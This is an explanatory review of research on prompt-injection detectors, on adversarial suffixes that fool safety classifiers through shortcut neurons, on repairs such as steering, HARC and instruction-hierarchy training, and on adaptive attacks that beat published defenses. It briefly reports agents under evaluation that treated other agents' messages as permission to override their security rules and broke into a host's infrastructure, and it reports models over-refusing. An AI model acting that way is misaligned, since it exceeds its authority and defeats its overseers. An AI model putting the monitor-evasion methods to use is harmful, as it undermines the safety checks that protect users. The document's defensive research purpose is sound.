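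Many probes detect whether a prompt contains an injection, but an agent may read an injection and ignore it. *PIShield* (2025), for example, classifies the activation at the last token of the prompt. Its developers report that it rarely missed adaptive attacks, and that optimizing an injection to control the model made it easier to detect. When Gupta and Tembey adapted this probe, it was worse at detecting the attacks that worked:

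| Model | AUROC, failed attacks | AUROC, successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.98 | 0.82 |

An obvious injection may be easy both for the probe to detect and for the model to reject. But a model can also recognize an injection without resisting it. Gupta and Tembey cite *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), which examined 634 turns where a probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of them, Qwen3 8B explicitly recognized the risk but took no defensive action.

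*Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?*, a 2026 workshop paper, therefore addresses a more useful question, which is whether the model is carrying out the original task or the injected one. The researchers trained linear probes at each layer and found a signal that separates the two. It generalized across models, injection wordings and injected tasks, and to established benchmarks, including parts of IH-Bench.

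This transfer is broader than what Balp-Straffon and colleagues found between categories of instruction conflict, where their probes did little better than chance. The difference may be that carrying out an injected task instead of the original has a common signature, even if conflicts between system and user instructions don't. However, new wordings are a weaker test of generalization than new applications or attacks optimized against the probe.

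A probe like this may be detecting the reply that the model is preparing, as with the probes for instruction conflicts. That would be a serious problem for a theory of authority, but a detector could still use the signal to stop an agent before it acts.

Qin and colleagues provide more evidence that probes should target the outcome. According to Gupta and Tembey, their detection probe separated injections from harmless prompts perfectly. Among the injections, though, the same score had an AUROC of only 0.71 for predicting which would succeed, while a probe trained on the outcome reached 0.95.

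### Monitors with shortcuts of their own

A monitor is also a trained model, so an optimized string can exploit it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, from another 2026 workshop, traced how GCG suffixes fool four safety classifiers. All four are BERT-family models, in which tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. A suffix can therefore change the activations at the request's tokens, which it can't do in a chat model.

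The researchers used activation patching and a faster approximation of it to find which activations cause the wrong classification. The signal behind the error first forms at the suffix tokens in the early MLP layers, the small networks that process each position separately. Attention then carries it to the rest of the text. This transfer depends on the suffix tokens' keys, the vectors an attention head compares with a vector from the reading position to calculate attention scores.

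Attention is therefore only part of the mechanism in these classifiers. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not determine what the MLP layers do when a suffix dominates attention in a chat model. Mehrbod and colleagues found MLP layers in their jailbreak circuit. The same sequence may occur in chat models, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Separately optimized suffixes relied on the same small set of MLP neurons. The researchers interpreted what those neurons respond to and used this to write readable text that also fooled the classifiers. The text also worked on NemoGuard safety monitors, which are about ten times larger than the classifiers.

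This is good evidence of a shortcut, meaning a feature that helped the classifier in training but isn't what makes a text harmful or harmless. Suppose nearly all the cooking texts in a training set are harmless. The classifier can improve its accuracy by treating cooking words as a sign of safety, but it will then underestimate the harm in a request that contains them. A GCG search can find such a feature without information about its origin. The transfer to larger monitors suggests that different monitors learn some of the same shortcuts, perhaps because their training data is similar.

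*Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem without optimized strings. Safety classifiers often relied on particular keywords and performed worse when the distribution of keywords changed. Reducing this reliance wasn't enough to make them robust, because they also had to learn the relevant features.

Probes on a model's own activations can learn shortcuts too. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* reports that seven simple statistics about text length and position in the conversation, computed without activations, gave AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test. The table compares a standard probe with one also trained on the first two kinds of harmless text. The figures are medians over six models, in applications that appeared in training.

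| Harmless text | Flagged by standard probe | Flagged after added training |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation without the injection | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% |

The new probe also had few false alarms in applications it hadn't seen in training. But at the default threshold, it caught only 58% of the injections without special formatting in those applications, while the standard probe caught 95%.

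### One attack in 10,000 prompts

False alarms matter so much because attacks are usually rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks, raises false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, and sees one attack in every 10,000 prompts. A million prompts then contain 100 attacks, of which it catches 95. They also contain 999,900 harmless prompts, which produce 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

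95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

If the detector blocked every prompt that it flagged, it would block about 105 harmless prompts for each attack it stopped. The result depends heavily on the attack rate and the false-alarm rate:

| Attack rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 49% |

AUROC doesn't show whether a detector can work at such low false-alarm rates. RTV had an AUROC of 0.99, yet its detection rate on the suffixes that beat JBShield fell from 100% to 81% when the false-alarm rate went from 5% to 1%. The test had only 200 harmless prompts, so a 1% rate means two false alarms. Researchers would need about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.01%.

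A detector with many false alarms can still be a useful low-compute first filter. In the example, it would send about 1% of the traffic to a slower check, such as a second language model that reads the conversation. Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. The paper estimates that if 1% of tool outputs contained attacks, the standard probe at its default threshold would send 315,000 of every million outputs to the slower check, compared with 74,000 after the added training. At one second per check, these would take about 88 hours and 21 hours, respectively.

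With a stricter threshold, chosen to flag 1% of normal outputs in the training applications, the improved probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In new applications it caught 82%.

### An alarm for mismatched roles

A detector could compare the role the application assigned to each stretch of text with a role probe's output, and raise an alarm when the probe classifies tool text as user or system text. This detector would target instruction authority directly, while the others detect its effects or signs of an attack.

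No published study seems to have tested this alarm on text in real tool messages. Gupta and Tembey's role probe came closest, but their prompts put the trusted task and the untrusted content in the same user message, so both had the same label. The probe therefore measured how much the untrusted text resembled system text, not whether the model mistook a tool's output for the user's words.

The role probe's AUROCs on successful attacks, about 0.8 on both models, would also be too low for detecting rare attacks. If the scores for attacks and harmless prompts were normally distributed with equal spread, the probe would catch about 15% of successful attacks on Qwen and 13% on Gemma at a 1% false-alarm rate. By the same calculation, the adapted Attention Tracker would catch about 49% on Qwen and 27% on Gemma.

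Harmless text could also cause many mismatches. Ye and colleagues found that style outweighs tags, so text that sounds like a user still scores mostly as user text even inside tool tags. An assistant that reads email would see such text constantly, because people email each other questions and requests. An alarm based on these mismatches would also miss a suffix in the user's own message if the suffix only made the model less likely to refuse.

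A mismatch might work better when combined with a probe that identifies which task the model is carrying out. An email that scores as user text would then raise an alarm only if the agent also seemed to be leaving its original task. A fair test would compare this combination with each probe alone on real tool messages that include harmless requests from one person to another.

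## Repairing models with what interpretability has found

A repair changes the model, or the computation it runs, so that an attack loses its effect, whereas a detector only decides which prompts to stop. Some repairs are meant to keep refusal intact when a suffix follows a harmful request, and others to make the model follow the order of priority among roles. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other, since an agent whose refusal is intact can still obey a command in a web page if the command is harmless.

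### Suppressing the strongest attention contributions

Ben-Tov and colleagues used their finding that suffixes dominate attention at the final template tokens to build a repair that needs no training. The method takes all the contributions that tokens of the user's text make to those template tokens, across all heads and layers, and multiplies the 1% with the highest attention scores by 0.1. It doesn't require identifying which tokens belong to a suffix, so it can run on every prompt.

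In the earlier example of dominance scores, the suffix contributed (3, 1), the request (0.5, −0.5) and everything else (0.5, 0.5). If the method caught the suffix's entire contribution, that contribution would shrink to (0.3, 0.1). The suffix's dominance score would fall from 0.76 to 0.24, and the request's would rise from 0.09 to 0.35.

The table shows the effect on attacks and on two tests of ordinary ability. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to an older model's.

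| Model | GCG success before | GCG success after | MMLU, points | AlpacaEval, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60% | 9% | −1.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60% | 16% | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | −0.6 | −1.6 |

The researchers chose each model's 1,500 prompts so that 60% were successful attacks, 20% were failures and 20% were borderline, which means the 60% doesn't measure how often GCG works on these models. Given this mix, suppression stopped at least 84% of the successful attacks on Gemma, 72% on Qwen and 60% on Llama. It also changed the wording of harmless replies more than the small utility losses suggest. Replies with and without suppression averaged 0.55 to 0.70 on a measure of shared word sequences, where identical texts score 1.

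The method acts after the model has calculated its attention scores, so within a layer it doesn't restore the attention that the suffix drew away from the request. Its success suggests that suffixes do harm through what they add to the template tokens, and not only by drawing attention away from the request. This evidence isn't conclusive, because reducing the suffix's influence in one layer may make the template tokens attend more to the request in the next.

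Ben-Tov and colleagues report no adaptive test. Every suffix in their evaluation came from a search against the unmodified model, so the results don't show what a search against the repaired model would find.

### Steering back toward refusal

Scherbakov and colleagues tried to reverse a suffix's effect directly. From their 1,036 concept directions, they took the five that GCG suffixes had shifted most at a layer about 80% of the way through each model. They then steered along one direction at a time, toward the safer of its two poles. If x is the activation at the last template token and v is a direction of length 1, the steered activation is

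x′ = x + α |x| v

where |x| is the length of the activation and α is the strength. At the highest strength, 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation itself. In the two-number example of the refusal signal, the suffix left an activation of (3, −1), which has a length of about 3.2 and a refusal projection of 1. Steering along the refusal direction at this strength would raise the projection to about 2.6, still well below the 5 that the request had on its own.

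The researchers scored the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 1. These are the averages over 520 requests:

| Model | Suffix, no steering | Random directions | Concept directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.527 | 0.377 | 0.079 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.340 | 0.332 | 0.201 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.101 | 0.103 | 0.091 |

Steering worked well on Qwen, although random vectors of the same size produced a third of the improvement. On Llama the effect was smaller, but random vectors produced almost none of it. Gemma had little harm to remove. The results may be somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the directions using the same attack prompts they tested them on.

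The researchers tested the steered models for side effects on 100 harmless prompts. Only Qwen refused any, at a rate of 0.6%. This is reassuring about everyday requests, but the test doesn't cover accuracy on difficult tasks or harmless requests that sound dangerous, which a push toward refusal is most likely to affect. They don't report an adaptive attack on these models.

### Training harm and refusal to rise together

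*HARC*, published in July 2026, repairs a model by changing its weights. It reports that jailbreaks can suppress the harm signal, the refusal signal or both. It also reports that the harm signal often appears while a model is writing a harmful answer, even if it didn't appear when the model read the prompt. The training therefore acts on both the prompt and the first 32 tokens of the reply.

Let p be the cosine between an activation and the harm direction at the last token of the request, and q the cosine with the refusal direction at the template tokens that follow. For a harmful request, the loss is

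L = max(0, m − p) + max(0, m − q)

where m is a margin that both cosines should reach. With an invented margin of 0.4, a request with p = 0.5 and q = 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.3. Training then raises the refusal signal and leaves the harm signal alone. For harmless requests, the loss penalizes any positive value of either cosine. Two further terms train the model to write refusals and keep its harmless replies close to the original model's.

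The "coupling" of harm and refusal that the developers describe is indirect. The loss trains the model to produce both signals on the same prompts, but nothing in it makes one depend on the other. The developers did find that the two directions became much more alike in the layers they trained.

The tests used four jailbreaks that work through persuasion, rewording, nested fiction or code. The table compares average attack success with refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. RepBend is an earlier method that also reshapes activations.

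| Version | Llama 3.1 8B: attacks succeed | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless refused | Qwen 2.5 7B: attacks succeed | Qwen 2.5 7B: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| *HARC* | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

The comparison with ordinary refusal training is the most informative because both methods used the same data. Adding the losses on activations reduced successful attacks further and made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests. Average scores on five ability tests barely changed.

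*HARC* was least effective against requests hidden in code, which still succeeded 29% of the time on Llama and 34% on Qwen. The models had shown little harm or refusal signal on these prompts before the method was applied. *HARC* strengthens a model's existing recognition of harm, so it is less effective when that recognition is missing.

The main evaluation leaves out GCG suffixes, and it is hard to predict how the method would handle them. A suffix that comes after the request can't change the harm signal at the request's own tokens, but the training targets the last token of the user's message, which in such an attack belongs to the suffix. The developers also didn't test adaptive attacks. They found that anyone with access to the weights could undo the repair by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples, perhaps because the repair changes such a small part of the model's activations.

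### Training on conflicts between roles

Repairs aimed at authority address a different failure. In a recent incident, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026), some of the agents treated messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages. A stronger refusal signal might have helped, but the error the paper describes was about who could give permission.

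The most direct repair is to train the model on conflicts between roles, as Wallace and colleagues did in 2024. OpenAI's newer version appears in Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*. They define the hierarchy in terms of acceptable replies. Let B₀ be all possible replies and C₁, C₂ and so on the replies that satisfy each role's instructions, from the highest role to the lowest. Then

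Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any reply in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

If the system prompt sets a limit of 50 words and the user asks for exactly 40, both constraints apply. If a web page then contains an instruction to write 100 words, the model can't satisfy that too and should ignore it.

Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train GPT-5 Mini on tasks simple enough for a short program to grade. In one task, the system message told the model to include a certain word. A second model, without safety training, then wrote a lower-ranked message meant to make GPT-5 Mini break the rule, tested it and revised it. This continued throughout training, so the attacks adapted as GPT-5 Mini improved.

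After training, average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In a separate test, 127 paid workers attacked the models, revising their attempts as they went and earning bonuses for success. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Adding a second check of each reply for violations lowered the trained model's rate to 7.1%. Training also modestly lowered scores on other measures. On realistic requests, GPT-5 Mini's replies beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model 66% of the time, down from 71%, and a user-preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

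The training also reduced unsafe answers from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system message contained a safety policy, without making the model less helpful. With the policy there, a harmful request conflicts with a system instruction, so training on authority can help the model refuse it. Guo and colleagues didn't report a test with GCG suffixes, which might still stop the model from using the policy.

Chen and colleagues trained on conflicts that look nothing like attacks. In one pair, the system message says to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user's message says to swap capitals and lowercase in the system message. Each instruction treats the other as text to process, and swapping their roles reverses the correct answer. The researchers used 9,544 such pairs and tested the models on more realistic conflicts, including commands in tool output. Their measure is

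conflict resistance = (performance with the conflict) / (performance without it)

so a model that completes 80% of tasks normally and 60% under conflict scores 75%. Training raised the average score by 34.3 points on Qwen3.5 9B and 19.4 on Gemma 4 12B. Performance without conflicts changed by +1.7 and −1.1 points. Chen and colleagues say they don't know whether the gains would survive adaptive attacks.

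### Position as a substitute for role

These gains don't show that the models learned to identify roles. Chat templates put the system message before the user's, so a model could answer all of Chen and colleagues' training examples correctly by obeying whichever instruction came first. The same rule would help with most injections, because the user's request normally comes before the web page the agent retrieves. Swapping the two instructions between roles prevents the model from relying on their content, but it doesn't separate role from position.

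Models do learn such shortcuts. *The Illusion of Role Separation*, by Wang and colleagues (2025), found that a model obeyed a system instruction less when it was moved away from the start of the text. Ye and colleagues summarize the paper's broader finding as follows. When the training data always pairs a role with the same kind of task or the same position, fine-tuning can teach the model to rely on those cues instead of the role. Their own finding that a correctly tagged system prompt had a system score of only 5% when it came later in the text is consistent with this.

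Guo and colleagues found that a model can easily learn a different shortcut, refusing requests because they look forbidden. Their training data included harmless requests that only look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message says isn't secret. Without these examples, the model refused too much, and its helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613. Its average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, so measuring robustness alone would have made it look like the better model.

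A similar remedy for position would be to vary the order and distance of messages in training, so that only the role predicts which instruction the model should follow. The simplest test is to put a correctly labeled system message after the user's and check whether the model still gives it priority.

### Marking every token with its role

Normally, only the tags at the start and end of a passage mark its role, and they may be thousands of tokens away from the text they apply to. Role embeddings mark every token instead. Before the first layer, a model converts each token into a vector called an embedding, and the application can alter that vector according to where the text came from.

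Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), which Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns one vector for each role and adds it to the embedding of every token in that role. ASIDE, by Zverev and colleagues (2025), instead rotates the embeddings of tokens that the model should treat as data. In a two-dimensional example, a token with the embedding (3, 1) would become (3, 3) inside a tool message if ISE's vector for tool text were (0, 2). A rotation by 90 degrees would turn it into (−1, 3). With either method, the same word enters the network as a different vector when it is data, and an attacker who can only write text can't change that.

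Even if an attacker can't forge the mark that shows a text's role, the model can still infer the role from the text's style. Attackers can't forge role tags either, yet in Ye and colleagues' experiments user-style text kept most of its user score inside tool tags. A mark on every token should be harder to lose over a long document, but later layers could still learn to give it little weight if style predicted the role well enough in training. Kariyappa and Suh (2025) addressed part of this problem by adding the hierarchy signal to the model's intermediate representations, so that later layers don't have to rely on a signal added only at the input.

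### How published defenses fared against adaptive attackers

Most of the results above come from attacks designed without the repair in mind. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against attacks tailored to each one. The original evaluations of most of these defenses had found attack success near zero. The adaptive attacks got past all 12 and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario they were given.

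Three of the 12 defenses train the model on examples of attacks. Meta SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions in data, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of agent tasks, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ, which has a similar aim, failed in every case. So did Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to divert its internal representations of harmful content.

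Circuit Breakers is the closest precedent for *HARC*. In *HARC*'s own comparison, fixed attacks on Llama succeeded against Circuit Breakers only 12% of the time. The two studies used different attacks and test sets, so the 12% and 100% figures aren't directly comparable. The gap between them is still a good reason not to assume that a determined attacker would succeed against *HARC* only 9.2% of the time.

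*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly reports bypassing all eight of the injection defenses it tested.

The one exception Nasr and colleagues allow among trained defenses comes from research on image classifiers. Training gave those classifiers meaningful robustness when the attacks were optimized during training against the current version of the model, but only to the types of attack used. Guo and colleagues' method comes close to this, and Milad Nasr and Kai Xiao worked on both papers. But when Guo and colleagues trained an automated attacker against their finished model, the attacker's success rate started low and kept rising. The added check on replies slowed the rise but didn't stop it.

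### Does training on attacks amount to memorization?

Ye and colleagues argue that a model can resist an injection through role perception or attack memorization. Suppose a web page tells an agent to upload a file of passwords. With role perception, the agent represents the page as data and ignores any command in it, however the attacker words it. With attack memorization, the agent resists because it learned in training that requests for password files are usually attacks. They conclude that current defenses rely on memorization, citing the success of adaptive attackers and their own finding that style and false declarations outweigh tags.

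They also expect memorization to have a drawback. A model that treats uploads as suspicious must also suspect the uploads its user wants. It then acts on its own judgment of what looks dangerous instead of on the user's authority.

The newer training results are difficult to explain as memorization of particular attacks. The workers attacking Guo and colleagues' model could keep changing their approach, but they still succeeded only a third as often after it was trained. Chen and colleagues' models improved on injections after training on text-processing puzzles, which contained no attacks to memorize. The predicted drawback was also small in one relevant test. When the system message allowed the model to reveal a password or similar secret, Guo and colleagues' model did the task 90% of the time, compared with 91% before training.

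But a model can generalize without perceiving roles. A rule like "obey the earliest instruction" would work against attacks the model has never seen, even though it doesn't depend on who wrote the instruction. Ye and colleagues' two categories leave out such rules. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that defenses don't depend on a reliable representation of an instruction's source, and the training results don't contradict that claim.

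Training can also be worthwhile even if it never produces a secure boundary. In Guo and colleagues' test, the success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 46 tries for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once against the original model, and about 173 against the trained one. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from their failures and some tasks are harder than others. The difference could still matter a great deal for a service that blocks users after repeated attempts, but it would matter much less if an attacker could run thousands of automated trials in private and then use the one that worked.

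Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to test whether a defense changes how a model represents roles or only teaches it to recognize more attack patterns. A researcher would train separate probes on the original and repaired models, because the repair may have moved the directions that the original probe reads. Each probe would then score user-style text inside tool tags, which had an average user score of 87.6% on gpt-oss-20b. A repair that improved how the model represents the text's source should lower that score substantially. If attacks became less successful while the score stayed high, the protection would have to come from something else, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests or to follow early instructions over later ones.

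Neutral text wouldn't be enough for this test on a model with role embeddings, because a probe could separate the roles just by reading the added marks, whether or not the model used them. But role embeddings also allow a more direct test of behavior, in which researchers change only the marks on a web page's tokens, from tool to user, and keep its text, tags and position the same. If the model then obeyed a command that it had ignored before, its resistance would depend on the marked source. If it still ignored the command, it would be relying on the tags, the position or the wording.
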